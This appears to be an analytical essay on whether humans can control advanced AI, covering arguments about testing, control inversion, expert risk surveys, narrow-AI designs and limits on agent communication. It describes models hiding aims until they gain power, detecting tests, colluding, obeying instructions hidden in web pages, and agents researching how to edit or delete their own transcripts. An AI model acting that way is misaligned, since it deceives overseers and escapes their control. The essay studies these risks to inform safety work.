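The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no amount of safety testing can succeed. He summarised his argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025). He reasons that researchers can observe only a finite number of a model's responses, and that infinitely many rules would produce exactly those responses, including rules that lead to harm later. He concludes that tests cannot show which rule a model has learned, so nobody can reliably know that it is safe.

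In Arvan's example, one model has learned to tell people the truth. Another has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. The two behave identically until then. That date has passed, but the example works just as well with a later one.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about colour in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means, roughly, green until some future date and blue afterwards. Nobody expects emeralds to turn blue, so fitting the evidence is not enough reason to take a rule seriously. Similarly, every test flight of an airliner is consistent with a rule that its wings stay on until 2040 and then fall off. Engineers dismiss this rule because they know what holds the wings on, and it does not depend on the year.

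Arvan accepts that people present the same problem. He concludes that societies will have to control AI as they control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But any evidence that deterrence works on an AI would also be finite. The same record of behaviour would fit both "obey the police" and "obey the police until I no longer need to", so if the argument rules out relying on tests, it also rules out relying on his remedy.

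Arvan is more persuasive when he turns from logic to how models behave. Unlike an airliner on a test flight, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. A model with harmful aims would have a reason to hide them until it had power. Researchers also have to extrapolate from simulations, because no one has tested a model by giving it real power over humanity. These are specific reasons to expect a model's behaviour to change, and there are no similar reasons to expect emeralds to change. These problems are also matters of degree, and researchers can try to reduce them.

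One way to reduce them is to look inside the model. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues for mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers can alter one part and see what changes, which gives causal evidence that tests of behaviour may miss. Arvan objects that they can do this only in a tiny fraction of the situations a model might face. That is true, but the model's parameters contain everything it has learned, whichever situations are tested. If its behaviour will change on a certain date, something in the parameters must respond to dates, though it may be very difficult to find. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* acknowledges that the methods are hard to scale up and that a network's internal representations may not match human concepts.

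### Command at one-fiftieth speed

Arvan worries about an AI that hides its aims. Aguirre argues that people would lose control even of a superintelligence that shared their aims completely. He makes the case in *Control Inversion*, a paper contending that superintelligent AI would take power away from the people who built it. He counts people as having meaningful control only if they can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. His central argument is roughly this:

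1. People control a system only if they can understand its decisions and correct them in time.
2. A superintelligence would decide much faster than people can follow, and for reasons more complicated than they can grasp.
3. By the time people understood one decision, the system would have made many others that depended on it.
4. So people would be in command only in name.

Aguirre compares humanity to a chief executive whose fast-growing company operates at fifty times her speed. In the hour she takes to read a report, her staff do more than a full working week of work. She can still give orders, but many will concern problems the staff dealt with long ago, and she knows only what they put in the report.

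Some researchers have already experienced a mild version of this. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), scientists who used groups of AI agents for research report that results arrived faster than they could review them. They call this an inconvenience in their own fields, but warn that in AI development it could mean developers no longer fully understand what they have built. They also say they are not qualified to judge how likely that is. They were better off than the slow executive because they could stop the agents and catch up on reviewing the results.

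The first premise is too strong as it stands, because people who know less often direct people who know more. Ministers command generals, and hospital boards employ surgeons whose operations no board member could perform. They set goals and budgets, consult rival experts and dismiss people who do badly, without needing to follow every decision.

It is less clear how far such authority extends. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people can control those in power by contesting their decisions. To do this, people have to recognise when a decision is arbitrary, which requires cognitive abilities similar to those of the decision-maker. A minister can usually tell when a general's plan is absurd, and if not, other generals can. With a superintelligence, the experts checking its plans would have to be AIs as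 well. Control would then depend on whether weaker judges can get the truth out of stronger systems, which researchers can at least measure with today's models.

Speed also matters less where an AI has to wait. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that real-world tests and official approvals take time however clever the agent is. Suppose a project needs 100 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for permission. An AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes the thinking in one day, but the project takes 11 days, so it is only 10 times faster. Waiting now takes up most of the project, so whoever grants permission has a larger effect on a fast agent than on a slow one.

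The same paper recommends physical keys and rules requiring several people to authorise an action. It accepts that an AI could bypass such barriers in purely digital settings, for example by transferring money at machine speed. The people holding the keys would also have to know which requests to refuse, so they would still face the problem of understanding.

Aguirre also argues that control is inherently adversarial, a contest with something faster and more strategic than people. This describes a system that is trying to escape. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, agree that controlling such a system may be nearly impossible if it is far more intelligent than people, but they point out that its designers choose its goals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith thinks people should be as wary of building smarter agents as chimpanzees should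 be of building humans, but he calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" because people will shape much of the process that produces these agents. Bales also says, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, that showing radical disempowerment is likely would take more work.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define an agent that follows a person's instructions to shut down and does not inappropriately influence that person. They show that such an agent would preserve human autonomy and avoid harming its user. Designers could aim to build an agent like this, but they would still need to know that they had succeeded, and a system that hid its aims could mislead them.

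If they did achieve it, the slow executive would be much better off. Staff who wanted her to stay in charge could stop at each major decision, explain the options in terms she understood, and wait for her answer. The company would then run much more slowly than it could, and Aguirre thinks competition and economic pressure would prevent this. That is probably his best argument, but it is about what companies and governments will do rather than what they could do. Aguirre accepts that there might be a technical route to a controlled superintelligence, through formally verified systems whose abilities developers expand gradually and with extreme care. He says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

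### What surveys of experts have found

The best-known survey to ask AI researchers about control dates from October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that 1,321 of them answered a question about how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. A smaller group answered a question about how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

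Those two figures are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people from the same pool answered the two versions, and the most natural explanation for the gap is that mentioning loss of control made respondents think of it. If a change of wording can double the median, the survey is much better evidence that many researchers took the risk seriously than of how large the risk was. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a different concern, that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view.

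*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* also reports asking 241 language models the extinction question. Almost all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models were trained on what people have written on the subject, so their answers are not independent of human opinion.

A larger poll found less concern. University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in summer 2024, before reasoning models appeared. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, and 9% said the opposite. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers described in their own words what worried them most, only 3% named out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The other 97% may still have thought it possible, since a researcher who gave extinction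 a 10% chance might worry more about something that was already happening.

More recent surveys address control less directly. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could favour that policy out of concern about misuse, unemployment or loss of control.

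The Institute for Security and Technology did ask about loss of control, but its 111 respondents were national security practitioners and policymakers. Tkeshelashvili (2026) presents the results in *AI and the Future of National Security*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that dozens of respondents put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Tkeshelashvili adds in the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. These answers are consistent if respondents distinguished AI that runs unsupervised from a loss of control that ends in catastrophe, but a headline figure alone can easily mislead.

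The Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, supported the project. The survey also closed before a series of incidents in which frontier models got out of control and breached computer security. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

### Individual judgements in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, warns of "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

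*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects numerical estimates from several researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would not make sense, because the researchers estimated different things. Williams's estimate could fall to a low number if governments acted, without any change in his view of the technology.

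At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that people do not know how to keep it under control. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reported both remarks. Christiano also said in a podcast that month that a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

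Others in 2026 saw less immediate danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, defines loss of control as AI coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It says that evidence of the relevant abilities is growing but that current systems are not yet capable enough. This is compatible with Christiano's forecast, which is about future systems. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, published in November, disagrees more clearly with that forecast. It predicts an "explosion in slow motion", in which major breakthroughs still take months or years, and says the imminent danger lies in how much critical infrastructure people hand over to AI.

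Expert testimony is most reliable about the present state of the field. Hinton says that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. He is well placed to notice such a gap in knowledge, and no one has produced a method that would prove him wrong. A forecast of takeover within three years is less reliable because it also depends on how fast companies advance, what governments do and how future systems behave, and nobody has a track record of predicting such an event. The forecasters are also not independent of one another, since many have worked together and read the same research.

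Even the most alarmed of them do not necessarily agree with Yampolskiy. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, which suggests he does not think this is impossible.

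## Proposals that limit what each system can do

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, developers could try to get most of its benefits from less capable systems. Since 2015 several researchers, and the head of Microsoft's AI division, have proposed ways to do this. They disagree about whether to limit what a system knows, the job it does, its freedom to act or the computing power it can use. Most want people to combine narrow systems under supervision, because a narrow system usually solves only part of a problem, and none of them insists on keeping the parts separate.

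### Modules that know very little

In 2015 Drexler considered a situation in which AI can rapidly improve itself, nobody understands how it works inside, and commercial pressure guarantees that people will use it anyway. He suggested having such an AI produce the smallest system that can still learn any subject, rather than make itself smarter.

Drexler calls this distillation. A program that has to be short leaves out whatever it can learn later, such as vocabulary, because a dictionary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach. Infants show that a learner can start without one. The distilled system could not work out the missing words, since it can't deduce from logic or mathematics whether people speak English or Klingon. He applies the same reasoning to plans against humanity. A specific plan for acting in the world must contain facts about the world, so removing those facts removes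 the plan, even if nobody has found it.

Developers would then teach each copy of this learner one subject, such as aircraft design, and record everything they taught it. They could compress each specialist a second time, so that it kept its skill but lost the ability to learn more. They could also reset it to the same saved state before every task, so that it carried nothing over from earlier ones.

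The specialists are meant to work together, as in an engineering system Drexler describes. One specialist discusses requirements with the customer and draws sketches, another turns these into a physical specification, and others propose designs and test them in simulation. A catalogue stores the best designs, so the system gets better at engineering even if no specialist remembers its work. The specialist that talks to people does no engineering, and those that do receive only physical descriptions.

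The scheme requires people to judge what a specialist could infer from its lessons. Drexler says the limits on what it could infer will sometimes be clear, but may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when the lessons include informal knowledge about the world. The scheme also requires the AI to become able to improve itself before it is dangerous enough to sabotage its own distillation. Drexler concedes that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system with "effectively unconstrained" abilities.

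The researcher Stuart Armstrong, who wrote up Drexler's idea in *Intelligence modules*, concentrated on how to make sure that a module really is narrow. He listed about a dozen possible safeguards, including these four tests:

- Length: the module should be as short as possible for its job, since anything the job doesn't need makes it longer.
- Distance: turning the module into something with other abilities should take many changes to its program.
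- Changed facts: the module should perform worse if the world were different, but not if the same facts arrived in a different form.
- Hostile use: the module should be of little use to an imaginary AI with opposite aims, even if that AI could alter a certain number of its bits.

The length test was Drexler's original idea, but it can favour a program that is more general than the job requires. A program that multiplies any two numbers can be very short, while one that works for only a thousand arbitrary pairs has to store a list of them. Drexler's distillation relies on this effect, because the compact system it produces is a general learner. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every job, for reasons closely related to the halting problem, so in practice testers could only compare the programs they had.

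The distance test looks more promising for neural networks, because researchers can measure how much retraining it takes to give a model a forbidden ability. But Armstrong did not say how to measure distance, and he presented his list as only the beginning of a definition.

### Services instead of an agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, shifted the emphasis from what a system knows to what job it does. He describes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of AI systems that each perform a bounded task. Some of them build new systems on request. If a hospital wanted software to read a new kind of scan, these development services would consult the doctors, then build, test and deliver it. Since people could order a system for any task, the collection would offer everything they might want from an AGI. It could do this at a superintelligent level without any single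 system having general abilities and long-term goals of its own.

Drexler's main example is translation. A very good translator needs to know about history, chemistry, sport and human motives, so limiting its knowledge would make it worse. But its only task is to translate the text it is given, and that task ends when the translation is done. Drexler concludes that developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows.

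Drexler thinks this is safer partly because of the goals involved. Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would lead an intelligent system to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost anything. Drexler points out that this applies only to goals that concern the future. A system that only has to translate one sentence gains nothing from acquiring another data centre, however intelligent it is.

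He also argues that optimising a system for one task makes it worse at others, provided that developers take into account how much computation the system uses. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, a component that does one job with as little computation as possible has none left for planning anything else.

CAIS also separates building a system from using it. An AI product can be competent without learning anything new, just as an engineer who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve engineering problems. Testers could therefore examine a fixed version, which avoids the difficulty of certifying a system that rewrites itself. But the whole collection would keep changing as it added services, so certifying it would raise the same difficulty.

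People could also monitor which services call on which others. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it used a service for synthesising neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning.

Drexler's claim that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value" has held up less well. A single language model can now do thousands of tasks that he expected separate services to do, and companies sell autonomous agents built on such models. He still expected someone to build AGI unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He also accepted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good development services would make AGI easier to build.

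Drexler revisited the idea in later articles in light of language models. He now recommends "open agencies", in which these models play different roles within a larger system that people guide. The models are general even when their roles are narrow.

### Tool AI and domain-specific superintelligence

Aguirre's Tool AI excludes only systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. He doesn't claim that the systems he would permit are harmless. In the "Engineering the future" chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, he compares a tool to a chainsaw, which injures people who use it badly, and an excluded system to a pet tiger, which may attack however well its owner behaves.

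Aguirre sets two conditions for meaningful human control. People must make the important decisions themselves, and where a system acts on its own, its makers must state and justify the probability that it will exceed its limits, as engineers do in other fields where failures can kill. He hopes developers can bring that probability close to zero by proving particular properties of the system, such as that a person can always shut it down. Developers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expects AI to help them with longer ones.

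For the composite systems he favours, the risk of the whole system cannot be calculated from the risk of each component alone. Suppose a system has ten components, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its limits on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one component exceeds its limits that day is about 1 in 1,000. But this excludes harm that the components cause in combination while each stays within its limits, which is what matters most to people worried about patchwork AGI.

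Aguirre calls his own proposal, Tool AI, only "probably" manageable, at least while it remains about as powerful as the most advanced systems of 2025. Today's systems are much stronger.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, sets a similar aim in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He announced a new team there to build very capable systems that tend to work in a single domain and have limited autonomy. These would not be superintelligences by Bostrom's definition.

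Suleyman argues that if a system keeps making itself smarter, people have to contain it permanently, and every company, start-up and government that has one must succeed. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how they could. He expects a series of more focused systems to pose less severe problems while still providing almost all the benefits.

Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for medical diagnosis. He reports that it solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. He describes MAI-DxO as an orchestrator, meaning that it directs other models. Its medical focus therefore comes from the job Microsoft gave it, and the models it directs need not be narrow.

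Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion for everyone that helps them learn, act and be productive, fits the proposal badly because it is hard to think of a domain that such a companion could leave out. The essay also gives no test for whether a system is specific enough to a domain, and no measure of how much autonomy is too much. It is better evidence of one company's stated intentions than of how to build a safe system. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster.

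### Bounded agents and limits on general models

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026), Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues proposed a research programme for building large systems out of limited agents. They call an agent bounded, relative to a set of goals, if some constraint on its information, design, resources or permissions prevents it from achieving all of them perfectly or without giving anything up. A narrow agent does very well on a small part of the possible goals. For example, a calculator is close to perfect at arithmetic but cannot prove a theorem.

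To limit what an agent can do, developers have to know which constraint affects its performance. Hyland and colleagues illustrate this with two chess programs. One stores positions from past games in a table with the move that worked best in each, and the other calculates ahead. More memory improves the first, but more computing time doesn't, because the program only looks up moves. The second gets stronger with more time, so a limit on computing time would restrain only that one.

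These proposals would define what each agent may observe, which tools it may use and what it must report. One rule is that no single agent should have all three of the permissions needed to read private data, take in untrusted web pages and send messages to the outside world. An agent with all three might obey an instruction hidden in a web page and leak the data. If different agents hold the permissions, an attacker has to get the instruction past the checks between them.

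Hyland and colleagues expect this to make checking easier, because an inspector could compare one agent with a short list of what it should and should not do instead of examining a huge model for everything it might do. After an accident, investigators could trace the failure to a particular agent or channel. The drawback is less general ability for the same amount of computing. They argue for this approach without testing it, and they say that nobody yet has a theory of which limits on resources produce which abilities. Existing methods for shrinking models mostly try to preserve what the models can do.

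They also point to successful systems made of limited parts, including living organisms, companies and scientific communities. Companies are a doubtful precedent for narrow AI because their employees are general intelligences. An accountant, for example, could learn to do most of the other jobs in the company. But companies do show that limited roles and permissions can be useful even when the people who hold them have general abilities, which supports Drexler's later proposal more than his first. The cells of an organism are a better example of parts that are themselves narrow.

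In the main report of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) start from general-purpose AI and ask how to limit it. They exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They identify a research direction for each of the three properties in Aguirre's scheme. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report.

Developers can limit an agent's autonomy through sandboxing, which restricts how it can affect the outside world. The report gives the example of an agent that destroyed a software company's files in July 2025. Developers can limit generality through "machine unlearning", which suppresses a model's abilities in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons. They can limit capability by using weaker models for easier tasks, since people often ask chatbots for simple facts or summaries that don't require the strongest model.

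Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods for avoiding dangerous abilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. They also note that unlearning sacrifices some legitimate uses, that researchers have struggled to make it last, and that limiting capability doesn't prevent someone from combining several harmless answers into a harmful one.

Unlearning also does little to limit a model's generality. A model that has lost its knowledge of dangerous pathogens can still write software, give legal advice and plan a project. Removing one field may prevent a particular kind of misuse, but turning the model into a narrow system would mean removing nearly everything else.

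The table compares what each proposal would limit and what it would still let people combine.

| Proposal | What it limits | What people may combine | Why it might be safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable modules (2015) | Knowledge, learning and memory | Specialists, to solve larger problems | A specialist lacks the facts it would need for a plan against people |
| AI services (2019) | Each system's task, time and computing | All services, including those that build new ones | Bounded tasks give a system no reason to seek power |
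| Tool AI (2025) | High autonomy, generality and capability in one system | Components that are not close to AGI, if people can monitor them | People make the important decisions |
| Humanist superintelligence (2025) | Domain and autonomy | Not specified | Focused systems may be easier to contain |
| Bounded multi-agent systems (2026) | Abilities, permissions and resources | Agents that communicate in ways people can read | People can check each agent and trace failures |
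| Limits on general-purpose models (2026) | Autonomy, generality or capability | Not specified | Models with high levels of all three are the hardest to control |

### General intelligence inside a narrow module

Armstrong himself worried that a module built to parse language might contain a general intelligence. Tests of its language skills would not reveal the problem. But *Intelligence modules* points out that anyone who changed the module's goal would then have a general intelligence pursuing the new one.

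The module could be dangerous even if nobody changed its goal, because a narrow goal does not guarantee narrow methods. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told Drexler that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers.

The 2015 and 2019 proposals suggest different reasons why a chess AI would not try to acquire more computers. Under the 2015 proposal, a chess machine distilled by Drexler's method would know nothing about the universe except chess, so it could not form such a plan. Under the 2019 proposal, a chess service would have a fixed amount of computing and perhaps ten seconds for each move. Acquiring more computers would take longer than that, so it would not help with the move.

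These replies work better for chess than for language. Penalising unnecessary computation removes only abilities that don't help with the task, and almost every ability helps a little with language. Drexler himself says that better translation will require broader and deeper knowledge of the world. A good language module will therefore probably be quite general, and penalising computation will not make it narrow.

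The remaining limit is the bounded task, which protects people only if the system pursues nothing beyond it. Developers can choose the task, but they cannot yet read a network's goals from its parameters to confirm that training produced the goal they intended. Limiting what a system can do therefore comes to depend on shaping its aims, which Bostrom calls motivation selection. Developers can still limit the damage by controlling what the system connects to. A translator that can only return text to a person has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can also send emails.

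### Too weak to matter or too general to be safe

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticizes several safety plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), partly through imaginary conversations. In one, an imaginary Drexler proposes splitting AI into separate services, none of which pursues goals about the future that conflict with people's. Soares replies that either the services will lack whatever makes intelligence powerful and be irrelevant, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He warns that he may be misrepresenting the people in his dialogues.

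Whether narrow services are "irrelevant" depends on what people need them to do. AlphaFold is very useful to biologists, but Soares has in mind the harder job of helping humanity end the period in which someone could build a catastrophic AGI. Narrow systems might well be too weak for that. But if governments can prevent dangerous projects by other means, such as the limits on computing power that Aguirre supports, then narrow systems only have to be useful enough for people to accept them in place of AGI.

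Soares also expects that someone else's undivided system would become catastrophically powerful before people with narrow AI could prevent it. This objection is about competition, so it would apply even if separate services were perfectly safe. If he is right, a company that adopted one of these designs alone might achieve little.

The dilemma came up again in a later online discussion, which also included a language model's imitation of Soares. Drexler attributed the dilemma to the imitation and replied that the imitation had confused the services model with a different argument. That argument, which makes "no assumption that intelligence must be limited", is that even superintelligent systems would have difficulty colluding against people under conditions that developers could easily create.

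In 2019, Drexler described the conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier or harder. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is hardest among many different systems that have no memory of earlier rounds, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan. Developers could therefore ask several systems to propose answers and several others to find faults in them. They have good reason to do this anyway, because it improves the answers.

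The protection that several critics provide depends heavily on how different the systems are. If five critics examine a deceptive answer and each has a 10% chance of missing the deception, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes. Today's leading models come from a few companies and learn from much of the same text, so the figure for a panel of them is probably in between. Critics also help only if people can tell when they are right.

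Drexler answers the dilemma by accepting that a single part may be generally intelligent, or even superintelligent. Safety then depends mainly on how the parts check one another and much less on how narrow they are. This position is coherent, but it does not remove the need to control superintelligent systems, as some may have hoped narrow AI would. Instead of controlling one such system, people would have to arrange many of them so that they control one another.

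### Useful abilities that are also dangerous

Limiting a system to one domain does not help if the useful and dangerous abilities belong to the same domain. For example, a chemistry model that predicts which molecules are poisonous can help people design safer drugs, but it can also help someone choose a poison to kill with. Bengio and colleagues note that some biology laboratory procedures are useful for both harmless and harmful experiments. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that planning, persuasion and strategic reasoning raise the same difficulty.

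Drexler noticed a version of this in 2015. Designing a circuit and planning a political strategy both involve working out how to reach a goal, and he describes them as lying on a continuum. A module excellent at engineering design might therefore have much of the skill that people fear in a strategic planner. In his scheme, the module would still lack knowledge of politics, so the protection would come from what developers had left out of its training.

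Hyland and colleagues suggest dividing the steps that lead to harm among agents, as well as the abilities. One agent may plan but not act, and another may act only after someone else has approved the plan. An agent that designs a dangerous molecule then cannot order the ingredients. This is a sensible precaution against a system that makes a mistake or pursues the wrong goal, but it does much less to stop a criminal, who can take the design and order the ingredients himself. The researchers accept that bounding is not a complete solution and that high-risk fields also need monitoring, outside checks and human oversight.

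Separate systems may even be easier for a determined person to misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that some harmful tasks can be split into parts that each look harmless. Someone could send each part to a different module, and no module would receive enough of the task to reveal its purpose. A single system given the whole request might refuse it.

To catch this, a person or system has to see all the requests together. In many designs that would be the orchestrator, which assigns the parts of a task and assembles the results. But an orchestrator with a complete view and broad authority could become the powerful general system that the design was meant to avoid, so Hyland and colleagues propose dividing its work among several orchestrators with limited powers.

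## Proposals that limit how systems communicate, up to passing every message through people

Even if every AI system keeps to its own job, a group of them may be able to do things that none could do alone. Some researchers therefore propose rules for the messages between systems, ranging from only recording them to holding each one until a person has read it.

### General intelligence from limited parts

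Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the best-known account of the danger in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that the first AGI may be a patchwork of agents, each passing the tasks it does badly to others that do them well.

Their example is a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in them. Agent A then summarizes the results. Together the agents can do financial analysis, which none of them can do alone.

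A leading model could now do all four jobs by itself, so the example is more useful for showing how systems can combine their abilities than as evidence that groups will overtake single models. It also covers only financial analysis. Tomašev and colleagues would count a network as a patchwork AGI only if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough fields to qualify as general.

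Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised agents to multiply mainly because the strongest models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Agents also need a way to find and use one another's skills. Developers have built shared standards for this, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. If so, restricting communication between agents is a promising way to prevent general capability from emerging.

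A patchwork AGI might form gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. Either way, people might not notice, because developers mostly test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about an unplanned patchwork than about a company deliberately building AGI out of modules, because the company could at least add safeguards along the way.

They also see an advantage in having many agents. People cannot easily follow what happens inside a large neural network, but they can regulate what passes between networks. This helps only if people can see and understand the messages.

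### Records and readable messages

The simplest rule is to let agents communicate freely but record everything. Tomašev and colleagues propose a ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the code in the next one. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, so investigators could trace an accident through the whole chain of agents.

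Agents must not be able to alter the record. According to *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), a Microsoft safety report describes an incident in which agents researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts. Even a perfect record prevents nothing by itself, and it's of little use if its readers can't understand the messages.

The messages might make no sense to people, because neural networks do not have to communicate in words. They can exchange the long lists of numbers they compute with, which some researchers call "neuralese". Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models states that "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." The company's president, Brad Smith, warned in December 2026 that agents were already talking to one another in such a language (Scribner, 2026, *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*).

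Suleyman took a similar position a year earlier in Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025), arguing that people must be able to control AI in language they understand, and that staying in control will mean giving up some capability. He was discussing how people control AI, not how AI systems talk to one another. Extending his principle to messages between AI systems would mean allowing only ordinary language, which people can read and, if necessary, change or withhold.

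People can struggle to follow AI agents even when the agents use ordinary words. The AI company Emergence put agents into simulated towns, where they held jobs, earned money and voted. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes how one agent, running on a Mistral model, warned others that "the ledger remembers". The phrase meant that the town kept a record of what they did, so their reputations were at stake. Other agents picked it up without being taught it, and they used it more than 5,000 times. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and other leading developers also coined terms without being told to. When the researchers reviewed the transcripts, they could not at first understand much of the conversation.

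The headline about secret codes is exaggerated. Human workplaces develop jargon too, and "the ledger remembers" is easy to understand once someone explains it. Nothing about the phrase suggests that the agents were hiding anything. But somebody had to work out its meaning afterwards, and a person approving messages as they arrived would have to learn each new expression while the agents invented more. Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions, which may reveal what a word has come to mean.

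*agis as collectives*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that limiting how much AIs can send each other could make a group of them easier to interpret. A reader replied that if two AIs have one important bit of information to share and gigabytes of slightly useful information, a one-bit limit reveals what matters. The reader added that a tight limit also rewards compression, and a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who cannot unpack it. A limit on the length of messages therefore also needs a rule about their form.

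### Fixed interfaces, gateways and automatic limits

Hyland and colleagues recommend "typed" interfaces, which specify what kind of data an agent may receive and return. Agent C in the financial example might be allowed to return only a company's name, a year and two amounts of money. A simple program could reject anything else. The restriction also leaves little room for unintended content, since a field with 1,000 permitted values carries at most about ten bits of information.

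Programmers already build large applications from small services that call one another in this way. Hyland and colleagues point out that agents differ from those services because they can plan and respond strategically. Fixed interfaces also work only for exchanges that someone anticipated. If Agent C found a footnote about a lawsuit that could bankrupt the company, the interface would have no field for reporting it. Adding a comments field would solve that problem but allow free text again.

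Gateways restrict which agents may talk to each other. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing agents into groups by function, with firewalls between them. An agent that runs code could not directly call one with access to data, and would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. Every agent would also register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine its permissions.

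Another boundary would surround the whole group. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways instead of browsing the web, and a person would check payments and other consequential outputs before they took effect. The group needs these openings to be useful, but, as with boxing, each one is also a possible leak. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes such boundaries as more or less permeable and predicts that the choice will vary by sector. For example, agents might have to pass tests in a sealed environment before doing high-risk work, but not before low-risk work.

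Firewalls stay where people put them, but the abilities of a group can grow. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose automatic limits, modelled partly on the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. Monitors would look for signs such as these:

- a sudden rise in the group's success on test tasks
- an agent that creates new agents unusually fast
- a group that takes over a large share of the available computing power
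- a rapid increase in transactions between agents

The first response might be to slow one group down or charge it more for each exchange. A more serious warning could lead to quarantine, or a pause in all non-essential activity until someone finds the cause. Stopping an agent also means stopping the work it has delegated, so the system has to track every task that agents hand to one another.

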